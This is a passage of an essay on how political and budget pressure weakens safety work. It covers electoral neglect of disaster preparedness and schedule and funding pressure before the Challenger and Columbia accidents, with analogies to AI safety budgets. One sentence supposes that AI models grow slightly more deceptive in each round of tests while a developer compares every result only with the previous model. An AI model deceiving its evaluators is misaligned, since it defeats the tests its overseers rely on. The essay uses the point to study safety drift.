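4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle.
5. Flood defences and training keep working after that, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assume 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year. Together these divide the benefit by about 1.47 for each four-year cycle, so the total is $5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 and so on, or about $15.

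The $15 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about $3 to $27 from the first step alone. It is also an average, so if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects, the next dollar would achieve somewhat less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. But even $3 of avoided damage per dollar would be an excellent return, and voters gave no sign of noticing it.

Federal spending matched what voters rewarded. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, and the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness (all in 2008 prices). Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents, or less than 1 cent if we exclude a new firefighting grant programme that was mostly about terrorism.

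This doesn't prove that presidents were chasing votes. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that, after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, criticism had focused on the government's failure to help victims. Fear of blame can motivate disaster prevention, but here the blame was for a slow response, and a president could avoid such blame by spending more on relief.

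Voters may fail to reward spending on prevention even though most Americans in Gilens and colleagues' surveys wanted more of it. People can approve of flood control when an interviewer asks about it and still choose a president for other reasons. They may also be unaware of federal preparedness spending, which, excluding firefighting grants, came to 53 cents per resident in the three years before the 2004 election. Publicising safety work could earn a sponsor more credit if ignorance is the main problem, but it would achieve little if voters know about the work and don't care enough to change their vote. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

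### From national budgets to one safety budget

National budget studies can't detect changes to a programme as small as an AI safety team. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, a pre-election rise of 0.49% of GDP would be nearly $150 billion. The hypothetical $300 million request for alignment research described earlier is about one five-hundredth of that, so a president could cancel the whole programme before every election without visibly changing the national figures. The small average cycle is therefore no reason to think that a safety budget is secure. A large cycle wouldn't have shown that it was in danger either, since the extra money might have come from borrowing.

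Federal preparedness spending is a much better comparison. At $195 million a year, it was about the size of a large safety programme, and its benefits were also delayed, shared and hard to see. But Healy and Malhotra used records of federal spending by programme and county, and such records wouldn't show a manager moving chips from safety experiments to training the next model.

Elections can also harm a programme without causing a budget cycle, by keeping its funding too low every year. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest this kind of permanent neglect. Voters gave no credit for preparedness, whether the money was spent over three years or only in the last year before the vote. A sponsor who cared only about votes would therefore have no reason to fund preparedness at any point in the term. Healy and Malhotra did not test whether preparedness spending fell as each election approached.

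Without the firefighting grants, preparedness spending per resident rose from $1.41 in the three years before the 1988 election to $1.59 by the 2000 election, then fell by two-thirds, to 53 cents, in 2004. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. With the grants included, spending more than doubled, to $3.55. Similarly, if the sponsors of a public AGI developer became alarmed about foreign spies stealing its models, they might double its total "safety" budget to pay for security while cutting most of the funding for alignment research.

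## How did schedule pressure build up before Challenger?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. A joint in its right-hand booster rocket had let burning gas escape. The night before the launch, engineers had warned against going ahead. The inquiries into the accident show how an agency's staff respond when their sponsors want results, which national budget figures do not. They describe years of schedule pressure, meaning a push to meet deadlines at the expense of safety work.

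The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, reported in June 1986. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*, published that October, used much of the same evidence and blamed politicians more directly.

### A promise that needed frequent flights

NASA proposed the shuttle as the successor to the Apollo moon programme when the Vietnam War was straining the budget and many in Congress opposed paying for more exploration. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes how NASA's leaders got it approved. They made two claims to Congress that depended on the shuttle flying often: it would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites and experiments for paying customers,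 and it would make space flight "routine and economical".

The House Committee on Science and Technology put the programme's fixed costs at about $1.2 billion a year and the extra cost of each flight at about $60 million. The cost per flight was therefore:

$1.2 billion / flights per year + $60 million

| Flights per year | Cost per flight | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $360m | $1.44bn |
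| 9 | $193m | $1.74bn |
| 15 | $140m | $2.10bn |
| 24 | $110m | $2.64bn |

Flying more often lowered the cost of each flight but raised the total cost of the programme. NASA had promised its customers lower prices, so it had to keep raising the flight rate, and it needed money from Congress to cover the rising total.

NASA never reached its planned flight rate. In 1976 it predicted 49 flights in fiscal year 1984 and 58 in 1985. By August 1983, six weeks before fiscal 1984 began, it had cut those plans to 9 and 12, and it ended up flying 4 and 8.

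On 4 July 1982, the day the shuttle's fourth and last test flight ended, President Reagan announced that it would be the country's main launch vehicle for both military and civil missions. The programme's first priority was to become "fully operational and cost-effective". Two months earlier NASA's head, James Beggs, had told a Senate appropriations subcommittee that safety was one of the programme's main objectives, so nobody was openly putting the schedule first. But NASA had a reason to call the shuttle operational, because it wanted to start its next big project. In September 1983 Beggs argued that work on a space station could start at any time because the shuttle was now operational.

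In 1985 NASA projected 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, and the Rogers Commission found that this rate had already strained the system. NASA had scheduled 15 flights for 1986, but the commission doubted it could have managed that many.

### What gave way

The flight rate rose faster than the money, staff and equipment needed to support it. NASA had two simulators for training crews, enough for 12 to 15 flights a year, and planned to spread its small budget for improving them over ten years. Challenger's crew started training about three weeks late and made up the time by working up to 70 hours a week. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that crews due to fly later in 1986 would have needed so many simulator hours that somebody would have had to ask for a delay, for the first time in the programme.

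Spare parts ran short because NASA had repeatedly postponed buying them. In October 1985 managers at the Johnson Space Center calculated that they needed $285.3 million for spares and related support, and NASA cut that by $83.3 million. It made the cut when it reallocated its own funds, the last step in the budget year described earlier. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, called such postponements "intentional decisions" and said they had happened in several annual budgets.

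The postponements were also expensive. In one example from the commission, NASA postponed $11.2 million of purchases from fiscal 1986 and would have had to spend that amount in 1987 and another $21.6 million in 1988, almost three times what it had saved. In many cases the later spending was as much as seven times the savings. Managers still postponed purchases to stay within a single year's budget.

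Technicians took the missing parts from other shuttles. They took 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed for its last flight, and 85 for the flight before it. The average in 1984 and 1985 had been 14. Each swap doubled the work and gave people another chance to damage something.

The extra work fell on staff who were already tired. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, overtime reached almost 28% in some departments, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. The House committee found that one team leader worked 60, 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in the four weeks up to 31 January 1986. On 6 January, operators nearing the end of their third 12-hour night shift in a row accidentally drained 18,000 pounds (about eight tonnes) of liquid oxygen from a shuttle's fuel tank. The countdown stopped 31 seconds before lift-off; otherwise, the shuttle might not have reached orbit.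 Investigators named fatigue as a major cause of the incident.

The pace of flights affected what NASA knew about Challenger's joint, although none of these shortages made the joint fail. Managers held the main readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors did not finish examining that shuttle's boosters until four days after the review, when they found that hot gas had eroded a seal in one of the joints.

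### Late changes and seats for politicians

Planning for each flight began 15 months ahead, when NASA fixed the launch date and main cargo. Software, flight paths and crew training depended on those choices, so a late change meant redoing work on that flight and often on others. When one customer asked to delay its Westar satellite, NASA changed the main cargo of four flights. It could have charged customers penalties for such requests, but never did.

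Some of the changes were political. The commission's list for 1985 includes the late addition of Senator Jake Garn of Utah and Representative Bill Nelson of Florida to shuttle crews. Nelson joined the flight before Challenger's. That flight already had seven crew members when NASA added another passenger two months before the planned launch, so NASA moved a specialist from the satellite maker Hughes and his experiments to Challenger. Nelson later questioned witnesses in the House committee's inquiry.

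These seats were a small part of the problem, since customers' requests and hardware faults account for 12 of the 18 entries on the list. Still, Leonard Nicholson, a manager at Johnson, said that the staff who had to absorb late changes had complained to headquarters, but "the political aspects of the decision are so overwhelming" that their concerns carried little weight. A colleague, Harold Draughon, spent more than half his time on minor late additions, including an experiment with chicken eggs, when he should have been working on the rockets that push satellites into higher orbits.

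### A fault that became familiar

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, the second as a backup. In 1973 NASA chose Morton Thiokol to build the boosters, mainly because its bid was the cheapest. The selection board had ranked the company last of four on design and development, although it tied for second on overall suitability. Officials specifically praised the joint as reliable and economical.

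A test in 1977 showed that pressure made the joint open slightly when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo warning that hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophic failure. Thiokol didn't think the test proved there was a serious problem, and the joint stayed as it was.

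Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in a booster joint in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the joint's second O-ring might not work as a backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The Rogers Commission found that as flights continued and the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable.

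After a backup ring also showed damage in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which barred the shuttle from flying until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

### The night before the launch

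On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal a gap. On a call with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rubber O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight.

The engineers' evidence for delaying the launch was suggestive but thin. The flight at 53°F (12°C) had leaked the most soot past its seals, but another had leaked at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, admitted he couldn't quantify the danger.

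George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful missions. He said the shuttle might have to wait until April under such a rule.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the other engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching.

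Lund told the Rogers Commission that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night its managers found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. When the evidence is uncertain, whoever has to prove the case usually loses. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints for an AGI project would put the burden of proof on the developer, but at Thiokol that burden shifted within hours, without any change to the rules.

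The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to his thinking. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

### Pressure without an order

After the accident, the press reported rumours that someone outside NASA had pushed for the launch, perhaps so that the crew could speak to the president during his State of the Union address. Everyone with a key part in the launch decision told the Rogers Commission under oath that there had been no outside pressure. The commission also took sworn statements from many others, and everyone who would have arranged a link to the speech said that no such plan existed. NASA's practice was to wait at least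 48 hours after launch before scheduling a live conversation with a crew.

The commission found nothing to contradict these sworn denials, though they are imperfect evidence because the people who made them may have felt responsible for seven deaths. Mulloy and his colleagues also had little need for an order, because they already knew that NASA had planned 15 flights that year and that each delay would disrupt later flights.

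The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that Congress, the administration and the committee itself had helped create that pressure. Together they had made it policy for the shuttle to launch most of the non-communist world's payloads reliably and at a competitive price, and they had largely failed to notice the effect on safety. Because the committee had authorised the programme's funds, its admission is more credible than an accusation from a rival would be.

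NASA added to the pressure by volunteering for spectacular missions. In November 1984, for example, it retrieved two stranded satellites, a mission it planned and completed within ten months. The commission admired these missions but thought they drained resources from routine work. An ambitious agency can overcommit itself even when its sponsors would accept less.

Politicians' fear of being blamed for a disaster gave little protection against this one. Elected leaders can respond only to dangers they know about, and those who knew about this danger were mainly engineers and middle managers who thought they had it under control. The House committee conceded that it may have treated successful flights as a sign that the whole programme was sound.

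The two inquiries disagreed about how much senior managers knew about the joint. The Rogers Commission emphasised communication failures, especially Marshall's habit of keeping problems to itself. The House committee replied that every level of shuttle management had received information about the joint, including at a detailed headquarters briefing in August 1985, and that top technical staff had failed to grasp how serious the problem was. On the committee's account, better reporting alone wouldn't have stopped the launch.

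### Did managers know what they were trading?

Vaughan reconstructed nine years of decisions about the boosters, drawing on an archive of more than 200,000 documents, and stopped believing that NASA's managers knew the danger and gambled to protect the schedule. She calls that explanation the "amoral calculator" view, in which managers break rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her saying that the commission's report had first led her to expect it.

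In her account, the same sequence kept recurring:

1. A shuttle came back with a damaged seal, and engineers treated the damage as an increased risk.
2. They looked for a cause peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and ran tests and calculations to see how much damage the seal could take.
3. When the results showed a margin, they classified the risk as acceptable and recommended flying.
4. Most later flights came back without damage, which seemed to confirm the decision. When damage appeared again, the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted.

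The original design allowed no damage. Vaughan calls this drift normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat repeated departures from a design's requirements as acceptable. An AI developer could drift in the same way if its models became slightly more deceptive in each round of tests and it compared every result with the previous model's.

Politics still matters in this account, but its influence is harder to see. Vaughan argues that cost and schedule pressure affected engineers and managers before they began to weigh their options. They knew that the boosters worked but didn't fully understand why, and the schedule discouraged them from stopping flights for the long tests that might have told them. They could feel they were acting responsibly throughout because they were following NASA's procedures. Vaughan found that even the actions the commission had called violations complied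 with the agency's rules.

Boisjoly's testimony supports her. Even he had been comfortable flying with seals that sometimes eroded, but he objected to launching in weather outside past experience.

The House committee's findings are harder to reconcile with hers. The committee concluded that engineers at NASA and Thiokol had recognised the joint problem early enough to fix it before the accident, and that schedules and cost-cutting had taken priority over flight safety. It also thought that a senior Marshall manager might have broken the rules on readiness reviews by not telling headquarters about the telephone conference.

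NASA does seem to have knowingly traded away safety in some other decisions. Two shuttles were due to carry Centaur, a booster full of volatile fuel, in May 1986, to send spacecraft towards Jupiter. If they missed the launch period, they would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA planned safety improvements for the military version of Centaur but, in the rush, didn't approve them for these two flights. After the accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them. NASA also deliberately postponed the spare parts.

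Vaughan's explanation fits the O-rings better, because people came to accept the damage over years, including engineers who gained nothing from a launch. The calculating view fits Centaur and the spare parts, where managers could see what they were giving up. The difference matters for prevention, because penalties might deter a manager who knowingly skips a safety measure but would do little to deter people who believe they are following the rules. In both cases, though, the pressure came from a flight schedule that NASA couldn't safely meet.

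The House committee went further and argued that, without that pressure, NASA might have stopped flying months earlier to redesign the joint, or at least to understand it, though nobody can test that claim. The flight rate can't explain all the early mistakes, because NASA had tolerated the design since 1977, four years before the first flight. But by 1985 NASA was working on a repair programme expected to take 27 months, and chose to keep flying in the meantime.

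After the accident, NASA set up a new safety office that reported directly to the agency's head. In July 1986 NASA told the president that it would work out the "maximum achievable safe flight rate". The House committee worried that a maximum rate would again leave nothing spare for unexpected faults, and that NASA seemed once more to be choosing a number of flights and then looking for the resources. By 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up, many of the old practices had returned.

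## How did budgets and a deadline weaken safety before Columbia?

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a block of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit its left wing at about 500 miles an hour (800 km/h). When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

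The fullest account of the accident's causes is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The Board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, concluded that NASA's organizational culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam", and traced the accident partly to the politics of the 1990s. NASA averaged only about six flights a year before Columbia, and the pressure came from a shrinking budget and later a single deadline, rather than from the push to fly more and more often that preceded Challenger.

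### The same plans on less money

When the Cold War ended, NASA lost its best argument for a bigger budget. Its budget rose from $14.31 billion in fiscal year 1993 to $14.87 billion in fiscal year 2002. After inflation, that was a 13% fall, while the non-defence spending that Congress sets each year grew by 40%. NASA still kept all its main programmes, including the International Space Station, planetary probes and the shuttle, and in 1994 it also took on developing a new launch vehicle. In 1990, an advisory committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine had warned that NASA was "trying to do too much" and leaving too little margin for surprises.

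The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in that decade. It would have lost 13% if it had shared NASA's losses equally, so about two-thirds of the fall came from how officials divided NASA's money. In 1994 OMB, the White House budget office, made this worse by requiring NASA to pay for any space station overrun from its human space flight budget. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget, so the station's overruns came out of the shuttle's funding. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Gehman telling Senator John McCain that people had tried to wring money out of the shuttle.

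According to the Board, NASA also spent at least $650 million of its human space flight money on Russian hardware and services. It did so largely because the Clinton administration wanted to support Boris Yeltsin's government and stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Fewer people to check the work

Flying the shuttle took thousands of workers, so cutting staff was the main way to make it cheaper. NASA could also have saved money by closing one of its three human space flight centres, but the centres, their contractors and the members of Congress from their states resisted. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce fell by 42%, from 30,091 to 17,462. NASA's own shuttle staff, who oversaw the contractors, fell by 55%, from 3,781 to 1,718. At headquarters, the number fell from 120 to 12.

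The cuts began in 1991, less than three years after flights resumed following Challenger. The Board attributes them partly to a feeling that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built a bloated safety programme with too many layers of inspection. A long run without accidents can make safety work look wasteful, especially to an agency that needs savings.

The early cuts may have done little harm. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration found that most of them came from greater efficiency and didn't significantly affect what the programme could do. The pressure increased in early 1995, when the White House and Congress were trying to balance the federal budget. The shuttle programme calculated that it needed $2.5 billion more over five years than OMB was likely to approve. A NASA review concluded that the agency could cut another 5,900 people without compromising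 safety.

That March, an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended that NASA hand most of the shuttle work to a single company and oversee it less closely. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA had always used two teams of engineers, one from the government and one from the contractor, to check each other's work. In August, José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that the plan to end this practice was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger.

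NASA followed Kraft's advice and in 1996 signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of its two main shuttle contractors. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, and it kept 35% of any money it saved. By one estimate, NASA saved more than $1 billion in six years. The Board found no evidence that merging the contracts had itself made the shuttle riskier, but thought the transfer of responsibilities had made communication harder.

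Also in 1996, NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from headquarters back to the Johnson Space Center, undoing one of its main reforms after Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that this would restore a flawed structure. He resigned when NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, went ahead. By early 2000 NASA had accepted that it had cut too many people, and it began hiring again.

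### Upgrades for a shuttle that was about to retire

Between 1986 and 2002, NASA's planned date for replacing the shuttle slipped from 2002 to 2006, then to 2012, then to 2020 or later. This made safety upgrades hard to justify. An upgrade that takes four years to install gives only two years of use if the shuttle retires in six years, but fourteen if it retires in eighteen. Managers who expected the earlier date could reasonably decide that an upgrade was a waste of money, and they did so repeatedly while the shuttle kept flying. A public AGI developer could reason the same way about a model it expected to replace within months, and keep postponing the work that would make any of its models safer.

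The government also spent about $3.8 billion on replacement programmes, none of which produced a new shuttle. It spent $1.7 billion on the National Aerospace Plane, $1.3 billion on two experimental craft called the X-33 and X-34, and nearly $800 million on a later programme before changing course. The total was a billion dollars more than NASA's budget for shuttle upgrades from fiscal year 1994 to 2003.

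Yearly spending on shuttle upgrades fell from $454.5 million in fiscal 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999. That summer Goldin told the White House that the country faced a "Space Launch Crisis" and that the money for upgrades was too little to make the shuttle significantly safer. The White House proposed a safety upgrades initiative for fiscal 2001, but the Board found that it "had a short life span". In its fiscal 2002 request, NASA planned to spend $1.836 billion on upgrades over five years. A year later it had cut the planned amount by 34%, to $1.220 billion. The shuttle's running costs had risen while its total budget stayed fixed, so NASA used the upgrade money to keep it flying.

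NASA's buildings also deteriorated. At Kennedy, NASA put up nets and a second roof inside the Vehicle Assembly Building to stop falling concrete from hitting the shuttles. It asked OMB for $600 million to repair its ground facilities. OMB approved none of it, although Congress later added $25 million for the Vehicle Assembly Building.

The Board found that NASA had done little to make the shuttle more resistant to foam, but it is hard to show that any cancelled upgrade would have saved Columbia. The cameras that filmed each launch are the most direct link between tight budgets and the accident. Five ground sites were meant to track the shuttle. Two missed the foam strike because of their angle and the atmosphere, a third lost track of Columbia, a fourth was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and the last filmed only the top of the wing. The Board thought that cuts to the budget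 and the camera team had weakened NASA's ability to film launches. Without a clear picture, engineers estimated the damage with a formula that NASA had tested only on pieces about 400 times smaller than the one that hit Columbia.

### Looking for an election cycle

The Board published the shuttle's budget for each year, and these figures can be used to look for a political budget cycle in a programme where safety cost money. The fiscal years marked with an asterisk began about five weeks before a presidential election. The figures are in millions of dollars and are not adjusted for inflation.

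| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress's appropriation | NASA's final allocation | Spending on upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993* | 4,128.0 | 4,078.0 | 4,052.9 | – |
| 1994 | 4,196.1 | 3,778.7 | 3,772.3 | 454.5 |
| 1995 | 3,324.0 | 3,155.1 | 3,155.1 | 247.2 |
| 1996 | 3,231.8 | 3,178.8 | 3,143.8 | 224.5 |
| 1997* | 3,150.9 | 3,150.9 | 2,960.9 | 215.9 |
| 1998 | 2,977.8 | 2,927.8 | 2,912.8 | 206.7 |
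| 1999 | 3,059.0 | 3,028.0 | 2,998.3 | 175.2 |
| 2000 | 2,986.2 | 3,011.2 | 2,984.4 | 239.1 |
| 2001* | 3,165.7 | 3,125.7 | 3,118.8 | 289.3 |
| 2002 | 3,283.8 | 3,278.8 | 3,270.0 | 379.5 |
| 2003 | 3,208.0 | 3,252.8 | – | 347.5 |

No election pattern is visible in the shuttle's budget. NASA's final allocation for the shuttle fell by 5.8% in fiscal 1997 and rose by 4.5% in fiscal 2001, the only two presidential election cases that can be compared with the year before. Spending on upgrades fell slightly in 1997 and rose by 21% in 2001, but both changes continued earlier trends. By far the largest cut, 16% in fiscal 1995, came just before the 1994 midterm elections, but the shuttle's allocation rose by 2.9% before the 1998 midterms.

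Two presidential elections are far too few to rule out a cycle, and the small yearly changes may mean little. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *NASA's Space Shuttle Program* notes that Congress later cut $27.2 million from the account that held the shuttle's money in fiscal 1993, without specifying how much the shuttle should lose. The table does show a long decline followed by a partial recovery. The changes follow the drive to balance the budget, the station's overruns and Goldin's warning more closely than they follow the electoral calendar.

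### Who made the cuts

Most of the cuts to the shuttle budget were made before it reached Congress. The president's yearly request for the shuttle fell by about $1.2 billion between fiscal 1994 and 1998. From 1993 to 2002, Congress cut a total of $790 million from presidents' requests. More than half of that came in a single year, mainly because Congress cancelled a new booster motor.

NASA asked for some of the cuts that Congress made to the shuttle budget: $50 million for the space station in fiscal 1998, $31 million for other needs in 1999 and $40 million for a Mars initiative in 2001. NASA took another $344 million from the shuttle over the ten years, after Congress had voted. The largest transfer was $190 million to the station in 1997. A small part of the total was mandatory rescissions, which cancel money that Congress has already appropriated.

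We can't say exactly how much of the pressure on the shuttle's budget came from NASA's own choices. The Board writes that NASA could have eliminated major programmes but preferred to look for efficiencies, and that managers had "little choice" about cutting the shuttle's costs, given the priority of the station. These statements can both be true, because Goldin decided to keep every programme and the managers below him had to find the money. Congress also limited Goldin's options. Its members protected the space centres in their states, and the bills for fiscal 2002 contained about 140 special projects that would have taken $540 million from NASA's existing work. Elected officials gave NASA less than its plans would cost, and NASA took much of the difference from the shuttle programme, so the shuttle could become less safe without anyone in Washington deciding that it should.

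### A date to win back trust

When George W. Bush became president in January 2001, the space station was $4 billion over budget. His administration decided to stop at a smaller version called "core complete", with room for a crew of three. Its last American part was Node 2, a module to which Europe and Japan would connect their laboratories.

Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of OMB, told Congress that NASA's credibility depended on controlling the station's costs. A task force suggested limiting the shuttle to four flights a year to save money. Planners rearranged the flights to fit, which put the launch of Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The Board traced that date to this attempt to save money and mentioned no link to the presidential election nine months later.

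The task force also proposed that the government judge in the autumn of 2003 whether NASA had managed the programme well. If it had not, the station would never grow beyond core complete. O'Keefe endorsed this test in November 2001, saying it put the burden of proof on NASA's performance. A week later Bush nominated him to run NASA, so he now had to make sure that the agency passed the test he had backed for the White House.

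The Board describes NASA as "on probation", needing to prove that it could keep to a schedule and a budget. The Board thought the original launch date for Node 2 was realistic, and managers at first assumed they could have more time if they needed it. But as the launch approached, NASA's new leaders treated it as proof that their approach worked and dismissed suggestions that meeting the date would be difficult. The task force warned in December 2002 that the Node 2 schedule carried "significant risk".

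### How NASA used up its spare days

Before NASA began building the space station, it could launch other missions while it fixed a problem with one. Station parts had to go up in a fixed order, so a delay to one flight could delay all the later ones and use up the schedule's margin, the number of spare days left before the final date has to move. In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded the whole fleet. One shuttle was already in long-term maintenance, and managers decided to adapt Columbia for a station flight as soon as it returned from its January mission. By then NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

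The last part of the plan was the tightest, with four station flights in the five months from October 2003 to February 2004, a rate of nearly ten a year. In 1985, the year before the Challenger accident, NASA had struggled to fly nine.

Headquarters closely watched how many spare days the schedule had before the Node 2 launch. The shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and more than half of their slides were usually about this margin, even though the launch was still more than a year away. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. Employees found it funny because they didn't think NASA could meet the date, but they could see from it that headquarters cared about the date.

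NASA found extra days by planning work over the winter holidays, approving a third daily shift at Kennedy, doing more jobs at the same time and reducing some of the tests on station parts. In December 2002, the shuttle's manager showed O'Keefe a chart that listed reduced requirements for structural inspections among the steps that had recovered time. Training also slipped, and seven of the flight controllers for Columbia's last mission lacked current certification. NASA had assigned five of them to the next flight, which left them little time to renew it.

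In the same briefing, managers estimated that the shuttle programme could be up to 45 days late. Endeavour had to fly three of the remaining missions, including Node 2, and the schedule for preparing it between flights had no spare days. Managers thought each of these missions could slip by 15 days. They expected Node 2 to launch most likely between 19 March and 19 April, but the official target stayed at 19 February.

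Some of the pressure came from the staff's own habits. The Board found people worked furiously to find extra days and received praise for each one. Nobody wanted to be the one to say NASA couldn't make the date. One employee said that "at all costs we were marching to this date" and couldn't see why.

### The foam loss of October 2002

The shuttle's design rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris, but foam had come off and hit the shuttle since its first flight. The largest pieces came from a ramp of foam around the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle's nose. On 7 October 2002, a piece about 12 inches (30 cm) long broke off this ramp during a launch and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters.

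NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly". Under NASA's rules, the problem would then have to be fixed, or shown not to be dangerous, before the next launch. NASA had given this classification to every earlier ramp loss it had noticed. This time the shuttle's managers gave the loss a lower classification, an "action", and asked the fuel tank team to find the cause by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. NASA later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's mission.

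The managers discussed the foam at a review on 31 October. One slide justified flying on the incorrect grounds that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office, which was supposed to challenge the managers, gave them an estimate of 99% for the chance that foam would stay on that part of the tank. It counted only the 61 flights since the last ramp loss it knew of. It also included the ramp on the right side of the tank, which had never been seen to shed foam, and treated flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss. The Board later counted seven losses from the left ramp, including the one on Columbia's last flight, in 72 flights with good enough pictures, a rate of about 10%.

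NASA had a strong scheduling reason to avoid the higher classification. If the November flight had slipped past early December, the station crew would have stayed beyond the agreed 180-day limit, and NASA would have missed the date for Node 2. The Board concluded that the need to meet the Node 2 schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision. It inferred this from the timing and circumstances, not from any manager's admission.

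NASA had become used to foam loss long before the deadline existed, through the drift that Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, so the deadline can't explain everything. In 1992, one office closed an anomaly about a lost piece of ramp two days before the next flight by declaring the damage an "accepted flight risk". The higher classification might therefore have led to another quick excuse. But it would have forced managers to give a reason before the November launch, and the loss would have been harder to ignore when they reviewed Columbia's launch. The documents for that review don't mention the foam.

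While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers decided not to get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had attended the October review. She now wrote that the review's reasons for flying were "lousy", but most of her questions were about whether the foam would delay the next flight. The Board concluded that the programme as a whole worried more about the schedule than about the shuttle in orbit. When debris hit Atlantis in 1988, Mission Control had asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, but Columbia wasn't carrying an arm.

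### What the Board concluded about pressure

When the Board asked whether there had been undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date, several senior managers gave "a definite 'no'". The workforce disagreed, and some employees had contacted the Board about it unprompted. Some feared that the pressure would affect how people handled technical problems, even if nobody intended it to. The Board concluded that "the weight of evidence supports the workforce view".

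Both groups may have been describing what they saw. A manager who believed headquarters would grant a delay had no reason to feel threatened by the date. An employee who saw the countdown clock, the holiday shifts and the reduced tests had good reason to think no delay would come. Similarly, before Challenger, people knew what the agency wanted without being given an order. Asking leaders whether they have applied pressure is therefore a poor way to find out whether their staff feel it.

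The Board was cautious about blaming schedule pressure for the accident, writing only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both the October foam loss and the strike on Columbia. It was more confident that NASA had gradually accepted more risk to stay on schedule, until managers no longer knew how much they had taken on.

The Board was even more cautious about money. In July 2003, a month before the report came out, *Panelist Faults NASA Cutbacks* (Pianin, 2003) reported that the Board had found no evidence that the cuts led directly to the accident. In its final report, the Board wrote that "there is no straightforward answer" to whether the budgets had threatened safety. OMB and the congressional committees thought they were providing enough money, and NASA headquarters agreed until 1999. But the Board also judged that by 2003 the programme "was operating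 too close to too many margins". The news coverage left out some of this caution. On the day of publication, *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) stated simply that politics, budgets, schedule pressure and complacency had all helped to cause the accident.

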